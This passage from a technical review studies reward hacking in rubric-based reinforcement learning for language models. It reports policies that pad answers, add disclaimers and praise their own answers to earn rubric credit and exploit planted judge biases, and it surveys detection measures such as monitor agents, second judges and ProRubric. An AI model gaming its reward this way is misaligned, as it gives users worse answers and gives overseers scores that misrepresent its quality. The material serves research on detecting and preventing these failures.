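|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
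| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The loss was much smaller on HealthBench, where rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. Yet the trained model's score there had risen from 0.21 to 0.31. A substantial gain on a respected benchmark with criteria from physicians can therefore accompany a slight loss in overall quality, at least as judged by other models.

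The overall rating still fell when the judge was stronger, but by less. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of these four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

How much this proves depends on how far one trusts the rubric-free judges, whose instructions favoured short answers. The judges rated conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall mark. The prompt also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of errors would score worse. Many patients would agree with that standard, but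 a doctor looking for a thorough answer might not.

Other rubric-free judges have given mixed results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different way of adding up criteria. Two rubric-free judges in that paper preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. When two capable models disagree that much, neither model's preferences can establish whether the answers improved.

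Rubric scores and overall judgements don't normally conflict like this. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of research reports by existing agents and models, scored them with task-specific criteria, and asked other models to pick the better report without seeing the criteria. Seven large models chose the higher-scoring report in 75–92% of pairs. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison, the two kinds of judgement agreed on only 28% of questions. This difference suggests that the conflict comes from training against the rubric, since the agents and models in Liu and colleagues' study hadn't been trained against its criteria. However, Liu and colleagues matched the reports in each pair for length and had people remove pairs whose scores seemed completely wrong, and both steps would raise agreement.

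### Criteria that only ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encourage worse answers because they mostly specify what to include. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or bloated. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither type. In HealthBench, which includes penalties, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

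The next table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
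| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains came on disclaimers and topic mentions, which take little knowledge to add. Scores on criteria that require specific statements, which carry half of the weight, rose by only 12.5 points. The policy must know a fact to state it, and reinforcement learning without search gives it few ways to learn new facts.

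The rubrics are stricter than the term "presence-based" may suggest. A criterion that requires a specific correct statement checks that one fact, though not the rest of the answer.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, so that differences in question difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). Meeting the criteria about avoiding things had zero correlation with length.

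Presence-based criteria were not correlated with the share of claims that were wrong. Each claim was about as reliable as before, and the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. This may not be a loss for a reader who checks every claim, since they also get more correct information, but a reader who acts on the whole answer is more likely to act on a mistake.

This evidence is only correlational. Length, claims, errors and met criteria all increase during training, so they would correlate even if none caused another. Testing the explanation would require training the same policy twice, changing only the balance between the two types of criteria. The judge must also account for some of the extra length, because medical answers grew 4.1-fold with the weak judge and 2.8-fold with the strong one, although both used the same rubrics.

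### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in order to study them. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric, a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, and the policy trains on the total. Because the first score stays separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus while doing worse on the task.

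They tried four features: particular words, good wishes to the reader, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. Each was tested with Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one of health conversations and one of detailed instructions. Hacking began in six of the eight runs:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | health | 68 | 1.02 |
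| Particular words | health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Self-praise | health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Particular words | instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Rigid format | instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio shows whether good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers and 32 of 100 poor answers contained self-praise. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for good answers and 32/68, or 0.47, for poor ones, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53.

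Within each dataset, hacking began earlier in runs with higher odds ratios. A plausible reason is that GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so a feature that often accompanies good work becomes more common even before the policy has learned to produce it for the bonus. If good answers rarely have the feature, ordinary training tends to make it less common. With three runs per dataset, this ordering would appear in both datasets by chance one time in 36.

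How fast a policy exploits a bias after finding it seems to depend on how easily it can produce the favored feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for words, good wishes and self-praise, but only 66% for the rigid format. After hacking began, the first three spread quickly. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the format was the only feature that spread slowly.

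One of the two runs without hacking gave a bonus for good wishes in the instruction data, and the other gave one for the rigid format in the health data. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those runs. A policy can't learn from a bonus that none of its rollouts earns, though longer training might have changed the outcome.

The planted biases that took longest to appear in training did the most damage. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with a bonus for good wishes, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. A short experiment could miss the worst problem because self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear.

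Self-praise also occurs when nobody deliberately introduces a bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers from trained models that gained rubric credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the requirements. Their scores fell when a judge regraded them after being told not to reward such claims alone. After 600 steps in one run, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of questions, so the rubric provided no training signal on those questions.

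### Gains that survived a judge without the rubric

Rubric training doesn't always end this way. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, checked their gains with two judges that used no rubric and played no part in training. At the investment company Vanguard, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and preserving names and dates.

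A separate model, kept fixed during training, then answered each question from the search results, and the judges rated its answers from 1 to 10. Adding the rubric to a reward based only on search results raised the average rating from 7.43 to as much as 7.55 when the answering model saw three passages, and from 7.53 to as much as 7.62 when it saw ten. Both judges gave higher average ratings at every rubric weight tested.

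The gains are consistent but small, and the set-up made the failures described above unlikely. The policy wrote only a search query, so it couldn't pad the answer that the judges read. Between 55% and 85% of its reward came from an automatic check of whether the search had found passages containing the known answer. The rubric-free judges were also given the correct answer, which made their task much easier than comparing two open-ended reports. The experiment is better evidence for using a rubric to guide one step of a search, alongside such a check, than for rewarding whole reports by rubric.

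Goel and colleagues report the strongest counter-evidence. Their experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans in 70% of judgements, though the experts also found those plans more complicated. The training judge was a version of Qwen3-30B, the model line that did worst in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges, but this judge had a reference solution. The plans also became much longer in early runs, before Goel and colleagues imposed a word limit.

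Training with rubrics does not always make answers longer. In a small experiment in *Autorubric*, training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised the rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. These criteria often concern doing exactly what the user asked, so extra material earns less. But where training has made answers worse, shortening them may not fix the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical answers that were 42% shorter did no better on physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

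### What may carry over to agents that search and cite

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters that write a single answer without searching. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance. Their reference judges are also language models, which may miss the same errors as the training judges. No one has repeated the rubric-free comparison with experts reading the answers, so it is unclear whether doctors would also prefer the untrained model.

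The judge's errors probably carry over to deep research reports, and the reports' length may make them worse. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens. A 10,000-token report has many more passages that might seem to meet a criterion, and a policy has more room to add them. CHERRL's results suggest that if the judge over-credits headings, long lists and citations, a policy would exploit these features early, because good early reports probably have more of them than poor ones. This is an extrapolation from four planted biases in a small model.

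Citations give the judge something more definite to check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that cheaper judges can match leading ones on citation checks when the criteria are well specified. In *Chaining the Evidence*, human reviewers found that 95.1% of the judge's verdicts were correct on 164 criteria, most of which depend on whether cited sources support a claim. But that review covered only ten rollouts, all from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with the reference judges on 83% of medical verdicts before training, and that did not reveal how much undeserved credit the policy would later receive. Agents that cite can also take shortcuts, such as copying sources word for word, which DR Tulu's changing criteria sometimes penalise.

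The second failure may be harder to avoid because search lets an agent fill a report with claims that are true and well supported but useless to the reader. A citation reward would give the agent credit for them. Some training rubrics for research agents, such as DeepRubric's, have even fewer penalties than the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied. A word limit, as in Goel and colleagues' work, is harder to set for a research report because a good length depends on the question.

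The published results for research agents don't rule out this failure. DR Tulu gained nearly 15 points on HealthBench during reinforcement learning, but Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained about 10 points on the same benchmark while judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly worse than before. DR Tulu also improved on questions with short known answers, which is stronger evidence that it got better at finding facts, but not that its reports improved.

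## Detecting and reducing reward hacking

Developers can limit the harm from judge errors and rubric gaps by testing the reward before training, changing how it combines verdicts, watching for problems during training, and adjusting the final scores for length. The studies of these measures used models that answer without searching, so their effect on research agents is uncertain.

### Editing answers before training

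If an edit makes an answer worse but raises its score, training will probably teach the policy to write that way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests for this by editing 300 medical answers from an untrained model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100, under the usual weighted sum and under ProRubric, the paper's own way of combining verdicts.

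| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the score, so differences of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, gain one extra item, and score about six points higher. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, so the strongest incentive was to write more, even where the extra text had substance.

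The results depend on the rubric. Science criteria often require a derivation, and naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. Adding unrequested material still raised the science reward by 10.8 points. A developer should therefore repeat the test for each kind of question in the training set.

For a research agent, useful edits would include naming a source without using it, adding an accurate section on a side issue, and deleting the passage that answers the question. With 300 reports and five edited versions of each, the judge would grade 1,800 reports, including the originals. At the judge prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $70 with all 26 criteria in one call, or $610 with one criterion per call.

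The test finds weaknesses but doesn't fix them. RubricArmor repairs a rubric when a bad answer gets full marks, but a policy can also gain reward from bad answers that get partial marks, partly because of how the reward adds up verdicts.

### Why easy criteria can pay for a missed critical one

A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, whatever else the report contains. In the opening section's example, a report earns 5 points for explaining how the two approaches to corporate social responsibility reporting differ in scope, 3 for giving reasons for choosing an approach, and 2 for giving published standards as examples. Training favours the points that are easiest to gain, so a policy that has difficulty explaining the difference in scope can learn to earn the same 5 points from the other two criteria instead.

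*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports one test of raising the weights of the critical criteria to reduce reward hacking. Tripling those weights and removing the credit for formatting and duplicate criteria did not make the trained model's answers more appropriate. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so even with triple weight they probably carried less than half of the points.

ProRubric instead sorts the criteria into a few groups, and a group earns credit only if every criterion in it holds:

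**score = (sum of the weights of the groups that hold) ÷ (sum of all group weights)**

A group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. A penalty criterion counts as met when the report avoids the fault. Suppose the first group contains scope (5) and stakeholders (4), and the second contains reasons (3), standards (2) and the penalty for an unsupported claim (−4). Each group then has a weight of 9.

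| Report | What it contains | Weighted sum | Grouped score | Grouped advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | scope, stakeholders | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | stakeholders, reasons, standards, an unsupported claim | 0.36 | 0 | −1 |
| C | scope, stakeholders, reasons | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1 |
| D | scope, standards | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |

Report D's score falls from 0.50 to 0 because it completes neither group. Credit for its standards no longer makes up for the missing stakeholders. Report A's score falls from 0.64 to 0.50 because it completes only the first group.

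Grouping also discards useful information. A and C now tie, although only C explains the reasons for choosing an approach. A could also add an unsupported claim without lowering its score, because its second group has already failed. Under the weighted sum, that claim would lower A's score to 0.36. If the penalty were in the first group, A and C would score 13/18, or 0.72, and an unsupported claim would reduce either score to zero. Penalties therefore belong in groups that the policy usually completes.

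The value of meeting a criterion now depends on how often the policy also meets the other criteria in its group. Suppose the policy starts explaining the difference in scope in another 10% of its reports, independently of whether they cover stakeholders. Its average score rises by 0.04 if 80% of its reports cover stakeholders, but by only 0.005 if 10% do. Under the weighted sum, it would rise by 0.036 in either case.

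### How ProRubric writes its groups

In ProRubric, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group fails no matter what else the answer contains. The judge gives one verdict per paragraph instead of checking the original criteria one by one.

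One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless explanations |
| Expected examinations | 36 | leaves out scans of both regions |
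| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

ProRubric prevents trade-offs within a group, but it still adds the group scores together, so passing some groups can make up for failing another. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75, because the group that matters most to the patient has only about a quarter of the weight. A developer who considers one group indispensable would have to make the whole score depend on it, which the paper did not test.

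### What grouping achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored its answers to HealthBench conversations in two ways. "Coverage" uses the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. The results for trained models are averages of three runs:

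| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
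| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion on appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric did better on both, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. In one case, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The weighted-sum policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text. The ProRubric policy's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

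The size of these effects depends heavily on the judge. A second judge, from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training, 69.8 after training on the weighted sum and 75.9 after ProRubric. The order is the same, but the drop from training on the weighted sum is 8 points, compared with 28 under the first judge.

ProRubric may also be more elaborate than necessary. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10 worked just as well and requires no groups. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single mark did better overall than a weighted sum. But with a single mark, a developer can no longer compare separate verdicts with an expert's. The failure clauses raised appropriateness by only 2.3 points, less than the typical difference between runs.

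The simplest change was to add the same criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness by 8 points under the weighted sum and by 6 under ProRubric, without lowering coverage. The gain may overstate the benefit, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria. The judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the cases where the judge failed an untrained model's answer on this criterion, and rated 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

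Penalizing drift from the starting model is another compromise. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric's policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping nearly half of the coverage gain while losing only 6 points of appropriateness. With the same penalty, the weighted-sum policy scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

Supervised fine-tuning is a strong alternative to all of these. A model fine-tuned on example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, matched ProRubric's coverage and reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the untrained model. It also improved on the writing, dialogue and ResearchQA benchmarks, but fell below the untrained model on the multiple-choice tests MedQA (medicine) and GPQA-Diamond (science). On GPQA-Diamond, an 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points, while reinforcement learning gained about 7. Still, using a rubric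 to select examples may create less pressure to exploit it than using it as a reward.

### Where the judges disagreed

The two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that compared whole answers without the rubric also assessed models trained with ProRubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Subject | Reward used in training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
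|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weighted sum | 66% | 94% |
| Medicine | ProRubric | 33% | 80% |
| Science | weighted sum | 1% | 90% |
| Science | ProRubric | 2% | 60% |
| Dialogue | weighted sum | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | weighted sum | 0% | 1% |

In medicine, both judges rated the trained model higher when it had been trained with ProRubric, but they disagreed on whether it beat the untrained model. In writing, both almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, and its appropriateness also rose. The paper has no firm explanation for the writing result, but the result shows that training on a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse.

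The science result is most relevant to research agents because its questions came from ResearchQA. Training on the weighted sum made these answers more complete but more repetitive. Even among the trained answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed a criterion against repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments apparently favoured the extra content despite the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna's did not. Readers of research reports may be just as divided, so a developer should ask the intended readers before choosing a reward that favours completeness or brevity.

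ProRubric scored 61.1 on ResearchQA itself, compared with 62.9 for the weighted sum, a difference small enough to be noise. Its answers summarised the main approaches but sometimes left out minor ones, which a research agent's users may also want.

Long rubrics create another problem for grouping when a group earns credit only if all its criteria are met. Suppose a rubric has 24 criteria in four groups of six, and a policy meets each criterion half the time, independently. All eight of its reports would then score zero on about 60% of questions, and those questions would give GRPO no training signal. If the policy met each criterion 70% of the time, this would happen on only 2% of questions. Related criteria tend to be met or missed together, which would reduce the problem, but in the paper's test with all criteria in a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers still received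 identical rewards. Partial credit for each group did as well as all-or-nothing credit in the medical experiment, so it is probably the better choice for research reports.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang and colleagues leave out a random share of the criteria when they calculate the reward, always keeping at least three. They score all rollouts for a question on the same subset so that the rewards are comparable. They draw a new subset at the next step and use the full rubric for evaluation.

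Suppose one step leaves out the criterion on scope and the penalty for an unsupported claim. The remaining weights are 4, 3 and 2, so report A scores 0.44, B 1.00, C 0.78 and D 0.22. B, the worst report under the full rubric, now scores highest. Individual updates are therefore noisier and sometimes wrong. But over many steps each criterion is used equally often, so the average update points in roughly the same direction as with the full rubric.

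The noise itself may help. A report that depends on one trick scores well only when the subset includes the criterion that trick exploits, while a report that is better in many ways scores well with almost any subset. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They tested dropout on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with the same two judges as in the runs without dropout. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores from step 400 to step 600, late in training. The last column gives the best score the run without dropout reached at any point.

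| Benchmark and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| HealthBench Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

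Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, with gains of up to 3 points on HealthBench Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because they appear at every model size and both dropout rates. The 3-point gain on HealthBench Hard comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, the only one with a second run, which scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout.

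Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest model lost 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In every row, stopping the run without dropout at its best point would have scored higher than the late-training average with dropout. Dropout is a useful precaution for a developer who doesn't know when to stop, and it requires no extra judging.

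Dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. One rubric about a common elbow injury in toddlers has three criteria requiring the answer to say that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only one step out of eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so this requirement would be absent in half the steps. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of benchmark and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in an earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, at 25.1 versus 26.2.

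Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group. DR Tulu uses a similar rule to decide which of its evolving criteria to keep. The reweighted run scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 28.2 for an ordinary run. The two identical dropout runs differed by more than that, so the result is a reason to test DR Tulu's rule but not to reject it.

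Dropout leaves the average reward roughly the same, so it is unlikely to fix a rubric that mostly rewards more content. It is mainly useful against shortcuts that score well with the training judge.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward often keeps rising after the policy has stopped improving. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the "self-internalization gap", which measures how differently the policy writes with and without seeing the rubric.

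At each check, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric:

**gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it)**

Suppose the policy gives a typical token in these answers a probability of 0.60 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln(0.45) − ln(0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

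In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference judges' reward (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, even with the weak judge, where the reference reward peaked much earlier. Stopping 100 steps late would have lost little reward in the weak-judge medical run, because the reference reward fell only slightly after its peak.

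The gap does not show whether the rubric is missing criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

The measure would also need changes for a research agent, because an agent with the rubric in its prompt would search for different things, and because its rollouts contain retrieved text that it didn't write. Generating 3,000 research rollouts would take about as long as 12 of DR Tulu's training steps, or nearly five hours on its hardware.

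A simpler alternative is to grade reports with a second, stronger judge, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 training steps. A falling score from this judge suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The developer could also use the stronger judge to compare new reports with the starting model's, without the rubric, to look for problems that the criteria miss. Grading 300 reports of 12,000 tokens each on 26 criteria with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $23 if each report needed one call, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

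### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built an agent to find what the policy has learned to exploit, which neither a falling score nor the gap shows. The agent searches the logs of CHERRL, their test environment with planted biases. It sees the questions, rubrics, answers and rewards from each training step, but not the separate score for real quality. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it became common.

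The table compares the version that used Qwen3.5-plus with a simpler monitor that used the same model. The simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Hacking began | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Particular words | instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
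| Rigid format | instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words | health | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Good wishes | health | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Self-praise | health | 460 | 454 | missed |

The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the rigid format, which spread so gradually that Wang and colleagues consider any start between steps 301 and 443 reasonable. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found hacking in every run, but its estimates of the start were less accurate with all four models they tried. The specialised agent cost about $0.05 per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with an Opus model.

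The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than at describing it. In the run that rewarded good wishes, it instead reported padding with comments about the answer itself. Where the bias favoured particular words in health answers, it identified length as the cause, although it cited the right phrase as evidence. A developer repairing the reward would need to read the examples rather than rely on the agent's description.

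The test also doesn't measure how often the agent raises a false alarm, because all six runs contained hacking. Each run had one planted bias with a visible pattern, whereas a real judge has many biases, and some of its mistakes leave no repeated phrase or format. The agent examined complete logs after training, so it would have to run at intervals during training to warn of hacking early.

Research reports would also make the logs much longer. The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run on average, which is only enough to read about 140 reports of 12,000 tokens once, with no tokens left for anything else. The agent might work better on summaries or selected sections, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

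### Adjusting scores for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so some of a benchmark gain may come from length alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) corrects for this on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much the score rises with length. It then used that estimate to lower the scores of answers longer than 2,000 characters and raise the scores of shorter ones.

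On HealthBench Professional, every 500 extra characters cost 1.47 points. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with an average of 3,818 characters, so the adjustment is:

**57.2 − 1.47 × (3,818 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 51.9**

OpenAI reports 51.8, presumably because of rounding. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the five models on this benchmark, but it does on the original HealthBench, where it subtracts 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score there, at 64.2, and the lowest adjusted score, at 50.9, because its answers were the longest. On the consensus criteria, the adjustment subtracts only 0.20 points per 500 characters. Those criteria mostly describe general behaviours, so answers gain less from adding facts.

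These rates can't be applied directly to other models. The weighted-sum policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote about 11,700 characters per answer. At HealthBench's rate it would lose 58 points, more than the 32.1 it scored. That rate was estimated from OpenAI models whose answers averaged between about 2,200 and 4,900 characters, so it is weak evidence about 11,700-character answers and weaker still about research reports. A developer would have to estimate a new rate by having the same agent write reports of different lengths. Even then, a linear adjustment would deduct as much for a useful extra page as for a useless one.

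OpenAI presents the adjustment as a correction to evaluation scores, not as a training reward. Penalising length during training may help less than hoped. The weighted-sum policy lost reward for answers over 4,096 tokens, but its answers still grew to nearly four times their original length. They probably didn't often reach the limit. Lowering the limit made the answers shorter but not more appropriate.

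### Which measures to use

A developer should start with the edit test and a stronger second judge, because both use few resources and work with finished reports, so they need little change for agents that search. Random dropout is worth adding when training has to be long. Grouping needs a trial run first, since it could leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from. The only direct way to check for gaps in the rubric is to have people or models compare whole reports without seeing it.

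| Measure | Problem it addresses | Extra cost | Tested on search agents in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing sample answers | finds judge errors and gaps in the rubric | about $70 to $610 for 300 reports | no |
| RubricArmor | gaps that a model can find in advance | up to seven rounds of model calls per question | no |
| ProRubric | easy criteria that make up for critical ones | usually one model call per question, before training | no |
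| One overall mark for the whole rubric | easy criteria that make up for critical ones | little or none, but no separate verdicts to check | no |
| Evolving criteria | gaps that appear as the policy changes | a call to a strong model for each question at every step | yes, in DR Tulu |
| Rubric Dropout | shortcuts that exploit the training judge | almost none | no |
| Self-internalization gap | training past the point of real improvement | 3,000 answers per check, but no judge | no |
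| Stronger second judge, with the rubric | errors by the training judge | about $23 per check of 300 reports | no |
| Log-reading agent | repeated features that the judge overrates | about $0.05 per run for short answers, more for reports | no |
| Length adjustment | scores that rise with length alone | grading answers of several lengths | no |
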